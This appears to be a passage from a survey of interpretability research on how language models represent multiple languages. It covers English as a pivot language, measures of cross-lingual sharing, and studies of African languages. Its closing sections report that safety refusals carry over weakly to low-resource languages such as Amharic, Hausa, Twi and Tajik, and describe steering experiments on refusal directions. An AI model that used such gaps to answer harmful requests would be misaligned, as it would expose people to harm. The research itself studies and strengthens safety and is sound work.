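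| Swallow 13B | Llama 2's, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese when writing Japanese or Chinese, English when writing French |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 8% multilingual, the rest mainly English | English |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2's, then large Chinese collections | Chinese |
| Aya-23 8B | A balanced mix for 23 languages | Several, with English strongest |

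LLM-jp provides the most informative evidence that not every model uses English as a pivot. English was almost absent from its intermediate processing when it repeated Japanese words or completed Japanese definitions. Japanese was much more prominent than English when the model wrote in Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, but English was more prominent when it wrote in French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the output language. Swallow did not fit this pattern in one task, and the team could not establish why.

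Aya-23 is harder to interpret. While it translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese. Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the model draws on related languages. English was still the strongest, but it was also the language of the prompt, so it could appear there even if the model doesn't use it as an intermediate language. Cohere has not published Aya-23's training text, so outsiders can't check how balanced it is.

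The pivot may also affect the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2 correctly answered April, but its middle layers favoured September, when American schools start. September appeared in only one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. This is one question from a small set, but if the same thing happens with harder questions, the wrong answer may sometimes reach the output.

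In Swallow, the step from English to Japanese was fairly simple. The team averaged the difference between the activations at layers 26 and 40 for 30 pairs of words. Adding this average to the activation at layer 26 changed the lens's top word from English to Japanese. Most of the change was in a small number of the activation's 5,120 entries, so the model seems to store the choice of language partly separately from the meaning.

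### The opposite of "small" in Claude

The logit lens can only describe a layer in words from the model's vocabulary, so its output is always tied to particular languages. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) avoid this problem by breaking the computation into features, which can respond to the same idea in any language. In 2025 Anthropic used a CLT to trace how its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese.

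Mostly the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and together they activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and led the model to write "large" in that language. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language.

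The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a word similar to "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. In the first swap, the researchers set the new features to six times their normal strength, and the answer changed only at about four times, so the diagram probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

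English still had a special role, because the features for largeness raised the score of the English word more directly, while the French and Chinese words depended more on extra features for writing in those languages. Anthropic's researchers describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

Larger models seem to share more of their features between languages. According to Anthropic, the shared proportion in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model. Schut and colleagues had suspected the opposite. The two teams measured different things, and outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiment.

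### Small models trained with and without English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied only the models' mix of languages, which the studies above could not do. They trained nine small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

Five of the models use the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. For four of them, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and four other languages shared the rest equally, which left each with 2.5% in the 90% model. The fifth was trained on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. The remaining four models had 4 layers and about 69 million parameters, and were trained on simple children's stories in the same four mixtures.

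The team built one tokenizer for all the models from equal amounts of text in the five languages. It also trained the CLTs on equal numbers of activations from each language. Without these precautions, the tokenizer's vocabulary or the CLTs' dictionary could have made English seem dominant, regardless of what the models were doing.

The models would fit on a laptop, but the CLTs are much larger. The CLT for a 12-layer model has 24,576 features per layer and 78 decoder matrices, which comes to about 1.5 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as the model it describes. The project took thousands of GPU-hours, but the team released the models and the CLTs, so others can check the results without retraining them.

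To measure how multilingual a feature is, the team counted the text sequences in each language that activate it. If p₁ to p₅ are the five languages' shares of those sequences, the feature's language entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Dividing by log 5 puts the score between 0 and 1. A feature active only in French scores 0, because log 1 is 0. A feature split equally between French and German has a sum of log 2, so it scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1.

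| Shares of the sequences that activate the feature | Language entropy |
|---|---|
| 100% in one language | 0 |
| 50% in each of two languages | 0.43 |
| 60% in one language, 10% in each of the other four | 0.76 |
| 20% in each of five languages | 1 |

A feature can therefore lean strongly towards English and still get a high score, as in the third row. The score also depends only on where a feature is active, not on which words it promotes. A feature that responds to flowers in all five languages but mainly promotes the English word would get a perfect 1, as would a feature that responds to commas.

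In the 12-layer models, the average entropy, weighted by how often each feature is active, was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. This held for every mixture from 20% to 90% English and for the model with no English, where entropy peaked in layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, included for comparison, also had more multilingual middle layers, but its entropy had an unexplained jump in the last layer.

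The team also traced individual predictions, partly to see whether the shared features contribute meaningfully to them. When the models completed sentences such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers used features common to all five languages. Predictions of prepositions relied mostly on features for a single language, which agrees with Schut and colleagues' finding about small grammatical words. In the last layers, a few features were active on half or more of the tokens in their language. Switching off these features for one language and adding those for another made words in the second language much more likely, although producing the right word usually required further adjustments.

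Harrasse and colleagues found fewer of these very active features for a model's dominant language. They suggest that English is a default that needs less explicit signalling, as Anthropic had proposed for Claude.

Another of their results is harder to use. They report that the overlap between other languages' specific features and English ones rises from 77% to 84% as the share of English increases. But they call a feature specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, so overlaps this large should be almost impossible.

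### Whether the architecture explains the sharing

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared middle layers are a property of the architecture and do not depend on a dominant language. The model with no English supports the second point, because a language that a model was barely trained on can't be what connects its other languages.

The first half goes further than the evidence. The team varied the training text much more than the architecture, and the pattern disappeared in one of the few architectural variants, the 4-layer models, where entropy was about the same in every layer. The team suggests that a model needs a minimum size before its middle layers become distinct. But the small models also learned from simple stories instead of web pages, so either the depth or the text could be responsible. The flat curve shows only that no layer shares much more than the others, so there may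 still be sharing throughout these models.

The choice of languages also limits the claim. French and German share an alphabet and many words, and all five languages have plenty of text online. A model might share less with a language that has little text or a very different structure. The four languages in the model with no English also had equal weight. A more direct test of the pivot would be to train a model on 90% Arabic text and check whether its middle layers lean towards Arabic, as those of English-heavy models lean towards English. The team also did not establish how much the results vary between training runs.

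A more modest explanation that fits all the results is that a model trained to predict text in several languages can save capacity by using the same features for the same ideas. If the model is deep enough, it can do this in different layers from those that process the input and produce the output words. Sharing would then result from training as well as architecture, which would explain why it appears in models as different as a 178-million-parameter GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

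### Why Arabic still does worse

Despite this sharing, the models performed worst in Arabic on some tasks, even with training text balanced across languages. Harrasse and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tokenizer.

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between tokens and meaningful parts of words (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Tokens that are meaningless fragments | 89% | 58% |

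The tokenizer splits "reading" into two meaningful pieces, "read" and "ing", but splits the Arabic *tafaqad* ("inspect") into *taf* and *qad*, which mean nothing. Arabic forms many words by inserting vowels between the three consonants of a root, so a tokenizer that merges neighbouring letters often can't isolate the root. This happened even though the languages had equal amounts of text, and the team found no sign that Arabic had received too little of the vocabulary.

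The first few layers have to reassemble Arabic words before the model can process their meaning. Arabic still reaches the shared middle layers, but with a weaker signal.

The share of English in the training data also matters. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English did not activate a group of features for men and women that it used in most other languages. Models trained on 50% English or less did activate the group. When the team added the missing features to the 90% model by hand, that model gave the right answer. The team grouped the features by judgement and tried many intervention strengths before finding one that worked, so the result is better evidence that the features can produce the answer than that their absence fully explains the error.

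Fine-tuning the models on Arabic, Chinese or German changed the last layers most. These layers select words in a particular language, which suggests that much of the gap comes from expressing the answer in that language.

### Repairing answers through the English route

If a model processes other languages through English, strengthening that pathway should improve its answers in those languages. Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Paths Not Taken* (2025) on Llama 3.2 3B, using 2,862 facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish.

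When the model answered correctly in another language, the logit lens showed the English answer first, usually by layer 21 of 28. The model was right only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of its errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to produce it in the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never became the top prediction.

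Poor translation skills did not explain the first kind of error. When the team simply asked for a translation of the answer, the model got 56.1% right. The team therefore calculated a translation vector:

v = average activation on translation prompts − average activation on factual questions

Adding v at layer 21 made the model behave more like it does when translating. When its middle layers contained the right English answer, its final answer was correct 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%.

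To address the second kind of error, the team averaged the activations from prompts that included five solved examples and added the result at layer 3. This recall vector made the right English answer appear more often. Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language where accuracy had been lowest.

These gains show that the model had knowledge it was failing to use, but they are weaker evidence that it reasons in English. The recall vector came from examples in several languages, so it may simply have made the task clearer to the model. The logit lens would also show the same English answers in the middle layers if the vector had strengthened a shared concept that lies close to English.

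Lu and colleagues also had the model translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This did worse than the vectors, which makes the simple version of the English route less likely, although errors at each step may have added up. Giving the model five examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors, so the vector method is more useful as an experiment than as a fix. They tested one English-heavy model and don't know whether the method would work on others.

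Some current models also use English in text that users can read. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested four models as agents that could call a translation tool while working on tasks in other languages. Removing the tool seemed at first to help all four, but after a correction for differences in length, removing it made their behaviour less consistent across languages, especially in models that relied more on English. Two models kept using English more than 99% of the time even when directly told not to. This visible use of English doesn't show what language, if any, the middle layers use.

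### What remains of the English result

The training mix explains much of why researchers found English in the middle layers of Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English. Using the same method, they found Japanese in LLM-jp and Chinese in Chinese-LLaMA-2. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a model's internal language. For a given model and method, the results changed little with the subject of the text or the list of candidate languages, but the pattern across layers varied substantially from model to model.

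The impression that models translate through English comes largely from the logit lens, which maps every activation to words. A concept shared by five languages therefore appears as a word from whichever language is closest to the activation. The same word would appear if the model were translating, so the logit lens can't distinguish the two cases.

The lean towards English also appears with activation patching, so it is not just an effect of the lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both methods in tests that started from English. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, the lens gave English function words a probability of about 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic letters stayed at 10% or less until layer 23, then reached 97%. Patching located the changes at mostly the same layers. The English in the prompts may have contributed,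 but both methods indicate that a model can settle on English and the Latin alphabet before it settles on the language it has to write.

The best-supported claim is that models use many of the same middle-layer features for different languages, whether or not English is one of them. In English-heavy models, these features lie closest to English words, especially nouns and verbs, and English is the easiest language for the model to produce. Much less evidence supports the idea that a model translates each question into English and answers it in English.

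English-only research is therefore most likely to generalise when it concerns the meaning of a sentence, which models seem to process in the middle layers. It is less informative about how a model assembles words from tokens or puts an answer into another language. The Arabic errors and the failed translations in Llama 3.2 both arose partly in those steps.

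## Four measures of shared representation that disagree

Researchers need to measure how much models share between languages to compare models or learn what kind of training leads to more sharing. They have proposed several measures, but usually tested each on only one or two model families. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) applied four measures to the same 21 models and got conflicting results.

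The models have between 125 million and 14 billion parameters and come from five families. BLOOM was trained on 46 languages and XGLM on 30, while OPT was trained mostly on English. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, are newer and were trained on far more text. The team ran 1,012 sentences through every model in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

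### What each measure counts

*CKA* (centred kernel alignment) compares patterns of similarity between sentences. Suppose a model has similar activations for two French sentences about the weather and different ones for a third about football. If the Arabic translations show the same pattern, CKA is high. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't require the two languages to use the same neurons.

*ANC* (average neuron-wise correlation) compares each neuron, meaning one number in the activation, with itself across languages. It correlates the neuron's values on French sentences with its values on their Arabic translations, then averages the absolute values of these correlations over all neurons. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, proposed ANC after finding a case where CKA failed. They trained a small multilingual model on a task in English,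 and its accuracy was 79% in English, 72% in French and 71% in Bulgarian. Yet the CKA similarity between languages in its later layers was near zero.

*Mixture-model dominance* comes from *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025). The method first finds the directions in which the activations vary most and keeps the fewest that cover 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two. It then describes each language as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread, and works out which cloud each token most probably belongs to. The score is the share of tokens assigned to another language's cloud, which is the error rate of a language classifier.

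*ILO* (interlingual local overlap) comes from Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*. In the version that Holmström and colleagues used, it takes 10,000 tokens from each language and finds the five nearest neighbours of each token. A language's score is

ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

where B is the share of its tokens with at least three other languages among their five neighbours, and R is the share of the nine other languages that appear near any of its tokens. A single neighbour is enough for a language to count towards R, so B probably decides most of the score. If R is 1, an ILO of 0.44 means that about 28% of the tokens have such a mixed neighbourhood.

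### Why unrelated vectors can look alike

Researchers often compare two activations by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Now give both a third coordinate of 10:

cosine of (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) = 100 / 101 ≈ 0.99

The vectors differ as much as before, but the large shared coordinate raises their cosine. Even (1, 0, 10) and (−1, 0, 10), which would be opposites without the third coordinate, have a cosine of 0.98. All these vectors lie in a narrow cone around the third axis, a condition called *anisotropy*. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found anisotropy in every layer of three early language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In the layers where Holmström and colleagues' models share most, the vectors of two random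 tokens have an average cosine of 0.86 to 0.99.

Subtracting the average vector removes a shared coordinate like the 10. When the team did this before calculating ILO, no model's score changed by more than 0.01. A shared coordinate doesn't affect ANC either, because a correlation already subtracts each neuron's average. Holmström and colleagues blame the shared direction for CKA's poor results, but their formula for CKA also subtracts the averages. A more likely cause is that CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, as Del and Fishel had suspected in their own failed case.

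Variance can also be concentrated in a few directions, and subtracting the average doesn't fix that. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but covering 98% of the variance takes 3,477 directions in OPT and only two in Qwen3. This difference makes the mixture-model measure misleading.

### How XGLM got the same score as OPT

As an outside check, the team measured *cross-lingual transfer*, which is how well a model performs a task in other languages after training on it only in English. The five tasks were reading comprehension, logical inference, common-sense questions, topic classification and finding answers in a text. The transfer score is the average over these tasks, and random guessing would score roughly 0.19.

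| Model | Mixture-model dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 of 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 of 2,048 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 of 1,024 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 of 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 of 4,096 |
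| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 of 2,048 |

XGLM shares as little between languages as OPT when measured by mixture-model dominance. But it transfers skills almost as well as the larger BLOOM model and has a slightly higher ILO.

A constructed example shows how both measures can be calculated correctly and still disagree. The first coordinate represents meaning and the second represents language, so that "dog" is (20, 1), *chien* is (20, −1), "house" is (2, 1) and *maison* is (2, −1). The nearest neighbour of "dog" is its French translation, so a neighbourhood measure indicates shared representation. A classifier can still identify the language from the second coordinate every time, so a measure based on classification errors indicates none. The first coordinate accounts for 98.8% of the variance. If a method keeps only that coordinate, "dog" and *chien* become identical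 and the classifier can do no better than chance.

In XGLM, the method kept most of the directions, so the classifier could still tell the languages apart and misclassified only 3% of tokens. The same happened in OPT. In BLOOM-7.1B, the method kept two directions, and the classifier misclassified 79% of tokens. Discarding directions therefore raised the scores of the models that XGLM was compared with, rather than lowering XGLM's own score. Qwen3-8B's score of 0.90 is exactly the error rate of random guessing among ten languages.

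The team confirmed this by training probes to name the language of a text from the kept directions, the discarded directions or the full activations. In the high-scoring layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, probes on the kept directions did no better than chance, while probes on the discarded ones were right 96 to 99% of the time. In XGLM and OPT, probes on the kept directions identified the language in every layer. Probes on the full activations were at least 96% accurate in every layer of every model, so all the models still encoded the language. Differences between models in mixture-model dominance mainly reflect how many directions the method keeps.

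Holmström and colleagues don't establish why two directions can hold nearly all the variance. The first token of each text may be the reason. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that this token often develops enormous activations in the middle layers of models, including BLOOM 1.7B. If one token in 30 has a vector 100 times as long as the others, it contributes 99.7% of the sum of all 30 squared lengths. When they stopped the first token's activations from growing in Llama 3 8B, the variance no longer collapsed into a few directions. Repeating the language comparison without first tokens would test whether those tokens explain the high scores.

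### The size threshold in BLOOM

BLOOM's developers published snapshots from training, so the team could also track when sharing appears. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, mixture-model dominance rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the 560-million-parameter model, it never exceeded 0.26. Holmström and colleagues infer that BLOOM needs between 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters to develop this kind of sharing. This threshold doesn't apply to all models, since Qwen3-0.6B scores 0.92.

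Because the measure is flawed, the apparent threshold may not be a threshold for sharing. Between the two BLOOM sizes, the number of directions kept falls from 20 to two, which would be enough to make the classifier fail. ILO in the finished models rises smoothly with size, from 0.25 to 0.30, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.40. Averaging the published task results gives a transfer score of 0.44 for the 560-million-parameter model and 0.47 for the next larger one, so crossing the threshold brought little practical benefit.

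Other studies of BLOOM also found no sharp divide. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) measured how far languages rely on the same neurons and found that this overlap tracked transfer throughout training, even in the 560-million-parameter model. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found no clear effect of size on neuron patterns in BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. Instruction training could have hidden a threshold, because it raised the smallest model's mixture-model dominance from 0.21 to 0.84. But the model's ILO also rose, from 0.25 to 0.37, so some of the change was probably real.

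### Which measure tracks transfer

Holmström and colleagues correlated each measure with the transfer score across all 21 models, then applied three controls. They removed the effect of model size, tested each task separately with a correction for running 20 tests, and shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times. The shuffling checks whether a measure does more than separate families with high transfer scores from families with low ones.

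| Measure | Correlation with transfer | With size removed | Tasks passed | Shuffles that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 1.4% |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 40% |
| Mixture-model dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 5.6% |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 93% |

Only ILO passed all three tests. ANC passed the first two but failed the shuffling test, so its high correlation depends on differences between model families. Without OPT, the one family that isn't multilingual, ILO's correlation falls to 0.78 and ANC's to 0.64.

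ILO predicts transfer well within most model families, but no better than model size does. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO rises with every step up in size, so it ranks the models exactly as their parameter counts do. In XGLM it does not, and its correlation with transfer is −0.10. The largest XGLM model has the family's lowest ILO (0.24) but its highest transfer score (0.60, the same as BLOOM-7.1B). Ranking models by size alone gives a correlation with transfer of at least 0.90 in all four families that have more than one model. One control removed the effect of size and another removed family differences, but no control removed both.

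Comparing languages within each model avoids this problem, because the size and family stay the same. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with a higher ILO tended to have better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.68. ANC between each language and English did about as well (0.77, also in 20 models). ILO is still the best-supported of the four measures, but its lead over ANC is narrower than the three controls suggest. The amount of training text could explain part of both results, since a model trained on more text in a language may both represent and handle that language better.

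All of these are correlations. Wilie and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems in English, and ILO fell in the early layers. When they froze the first 12 layers during training, ILO held steady and average accuracy in ten other languages was 26.7%, compared with 20.4% without freezing. But freezing layers preserves much more than the overlap between languages, so the overlap may not explain the higher accuracy.

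### Measures tested on one or two families

Shani and Basirat tested their measure on mGPT and BLOOM 1.7B, using 100 sentences per language because they lacked computing power. BLOOM 1.7B is one of the models in which Holmström and colleagues found only two directions left. Its scores would have looked normal without a model like XGLM for comparison. Wilie and colleagues calculated ILO for two models and wrote that it does not predict transfer, so the correlation of 0.90 goes beyond what they claimed for ILO. That correlation could shrink in the same way when someone tests a sixth family.

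Checking a measure this thoroughly takes a lot of compute. Holmström and colleagues had time on the Swedish supercomputer Berzelius, and they tried three to five learning rates for each of 105 combinations of model and task, or at least 315 training runs. Their main recommendation is that anyone who reports a sharing score also report the average cosine between random tokens and the number of directions that hold most of the variance. Calculating these two numbers requires no extra training, and the second would have revealed the problem with BLOOM.

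The ten languages are a more serious limit, because all of them have plenty of text online. Holmström and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ILO remains the most reliable measure for languages that are rare in training data. One reason to doubt it is that ILO checks which languages a token's neighbours come from, but not whether they mean the same thing. If a tokenizer breaks a language into meaningless fragments, those fragments could lie near meaningless fragments from other languages, and ILO would count them as shared. Del and Fishel likewise warn that languages with very little text may need tools other than ANC.

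Wilie and colleagues included 13 low-resource languages among their 31 and found weaker alignment for pairs that involved one. But they measured alignment with ANC, and their transfer tests covered few of these languages. Holmström and colleagues kept to ten languages so that every model would face nearly the same tests. Two of their five benchmarks, Belebele and SIB-200, cover more than 100 languages each, so researchers could run a partial check on low-resource languages now.

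## Research on African languages

People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, nearly a third of the world's total. In *The African Languages Lab* (2025), Issaka, Wang and colleagues searched four databases for papers on multilingual language models. For every paper that mentioned one of ten major African languages, they found 20 to 70 that mentioned one of ten major world languages, depending on the database. Resck and colleagues found that the interpretability papers they reviewed were also considerably skewed against low-resource languages. Most studies of how models process African languages internally date from 2025 or 2026, and researchers at African universities wrote several of them.

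### Standard tools for translation and sentiment

Some earlier work applies standard explanation tools to models used for one practical task. *Assessing interpretability in machine translation models for low-resource languages* (2024), a master's dissertation from the University of Pretoria, compares a large language model with a small transformer on two language pairs, Xhosa–Zulu and Tswana–Zulu. It examines the models' attention patterns and measures translation quality with automatic scores and human ratings. The larger model handled complex language better, and more training text generally improved the translations. Both of these conclusions are about translation quality. Attention patterns show which words a model could draw on, but without an intervention they don't show that it used them.

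*A Multilingual Sentiment Lexicon for Low-Resource Language Translation using Large Languages Models* (2024) covers Zulu, Sepedi, Afrikaans and Ciluba, a language of the Democratic Republic of Congo. It combines an expanded lexicon of words labelled by sentiment with machine-learning models, and reports better sentiment classification. Anyone who reads the language can check the lexicon's entries, which makes the system more transparent but reveals little about how a language model represents Zulu.

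### Probes and directions

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) examined how much language models encode about grammar and meaning in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Nigerian Pidgin. They work at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa and the University of Cape Town. They tested seven models similar to BERT, with 126 to 550 million parameters. Their labelled sentences came from Masakhane, a volunteer research community that has built datasets for many African languages.

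A probe can score well by memorising that a certain word is usually a verb. To correct for this, Aduah and Meyer gave every word a random part of speech, trained a second probe on these false labels and calculated

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

If a probe got 85% of the real labels right and 60% of the random ones, its selectivity would be 25 points. For five of the languages, all but Igbo, selectivity was positive in every layer and highest in the middle and later ones, as in earlier studies of better-resourced languages.

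In all but two cases, the best result for a language and task came from a model trained or adapted on that language. Both exceptions were for Luganda, where the best model had been adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages. Luganda belongs to the same Bantu family, so the model may have transferred what the languages have in common.

Said and Shock, working at the same two institutions, studied a much larger and newer model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, in *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026). They used Gemini to translate 1,628 English sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks into nine African languages, plus Danish, Finnish and Quechua. They then trained a probe on Gemma's activations for the English sentences to identify which of the four topics a sentence was about, and applied it to the translations. About a third of the way through the model, the probe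 was right 71% of the time in Danish, 61% in Swahili, 54% in Amharic and 26% in Yoruba, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemma could encode the topic differently in Yoruba, so the Yoruba result doesn't show that Gemma lacks the information.

Said and Shock also calculated, for each language, the direction that separates sentences about African places and foods from sentences about Western ones. In the same layer, the average cosine similarity of these directions was 0.75 between African languages and 0.35 between African and non-African ones. The directions were similar even across language families as distinct as those of Yoruba and Hausa. But no independent speaker had checked the translations, and Said and Shock warn that translation or tokenization could explain part of the pattern.

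The whole project used one rented 80 GB GPU and cost about $1,000. That included a second experiment, which steered Gemma towards content about Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya or South Africa, but only in English.

Closed models limit this kind of work too. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave stereotyped completions about race and ethnicity 39% of the time in English and 51% in Swahili. The study then applied the logit lens to an open model, Qwen2.5 3B, using 27 pairs of prompts, to see whether such differences arise inside a model or only at its output. Because GPT-5.2's internals are closed, the lens can't show where the difference in that model comes from.

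### Refusal signals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, mostly with English examples. Earlier research on English linked refusals to a single direction in a model's activations. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this signal remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The 15 authors include researchers at universities in Uganda, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Ghana and South Africa, as well as in Europe, North America and South Korea.

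The team translated an English collection of questions that models should not answer. Native speakers corrected the translations and then wrote a second version of each that sounded more natural in the local culture. The team ran both versions through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token. For each language, it calculated

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on safe prompts

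and compared the result with the English direction:

retained signal = 100% × (r_language · r_English) / (r_English · r_English)

A score of 100% means that harmful prompts shift the activations along the English direction as far as they do in English. A score of 0 means no shift, and a negative score means a shift the opposite way. These are the results for the corrected translations at layer 16 in three of the models:

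| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve scores are below 10%. The exception is Llama's score in Swahili. Native speakers who read the models' answers also noticed that Llama refused more appropriately in Swahili than in the other three languages. The fourth model, AfriqueQwen, often answered harmful requests even in English, so a model aimed at African languages doesn't necessarily refuse better.

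The scores look worse than they are, because 100% is an unrealistic target. The retained signal equals the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Judging from the published figures, the African-language directions were only 28 to 60% as long as the English one, so even perfectly parallel directions would have scored no higher than that. The main problem is that most of the African-language directions had little in common with the English one. Every cosine was between −0.15 and 0.15, except for Swahili in Llama, which had a cosine of 0.46.

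The culturally adapted prompts gave similar scores. Their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of the plain translations. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the meaning but fail to connect it to refusal. The evidence is weak because the team subtracted the same average over safe prompts from both versions, which by itself makes the two directions similar.

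To connect the activations to behaviour, the team calculated the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. This measure misses refusals in unexpected words or languages. Some models also produced repetitive or garbled text, and Qwen2.5 often corrupted the Amharic script. Poor tokenization may have distorted the activations before any safety mechanism could take effect, and the team did not intervene on the activations to test for a cause.

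### Languages that share the direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, a NeurIPS paper from LMU Munich that covers 14 languages. They found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Changing a model's activations along the direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai also affected refusals in the other languages.

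The title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses harmful requests reliably. Yoruba, the only sub-Saharan language in the sample, did not qualify. Gemma 2 9B answered 0.4% of these requests in English and 56.6% in Yoruba. The Munich team and Oppong's team therefore had only English in common, and both can be right about the languages they tested.

The Munich paper also states that the shared direction does not seem to depend on how well resourced a language is. Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that this goes too far, because Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the sample. Ivanova, also at LMU Munich, repeated the study on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba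 differed substantially.

Strengthening the English refusal signal also worked unevenly across languages, cutting the share of harmful requests the model answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Neither Bashkir nor Tajik is African, so the weak transfer probably has more to do with scarce training data than with anything particular to African languages.

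The Munich results also suggest a way to improve Oppong's experiment. Oppong and colleagues wanted to include a language that has a moderate amount of text and in which small models refuse reliably, but thought none existed. Thai comes close, because Gemma 2 9B answered only 4.5% of harmful requests in it. Measuring the retained signal in Thai would show what score to expect when refusals carry over.

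### Harmfulness without refusal

A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tried to separate the two explanations in 23 languages. They calculated one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

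On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The averages hide large differences, as the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests show:

| Model | Swahili, harmful / harmless | Amharic, harmful / harmless | Yoruba, harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% / 1% | 73% / 14% | 67% / 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% / 1% | 10% / 7% | 21% / 10% |
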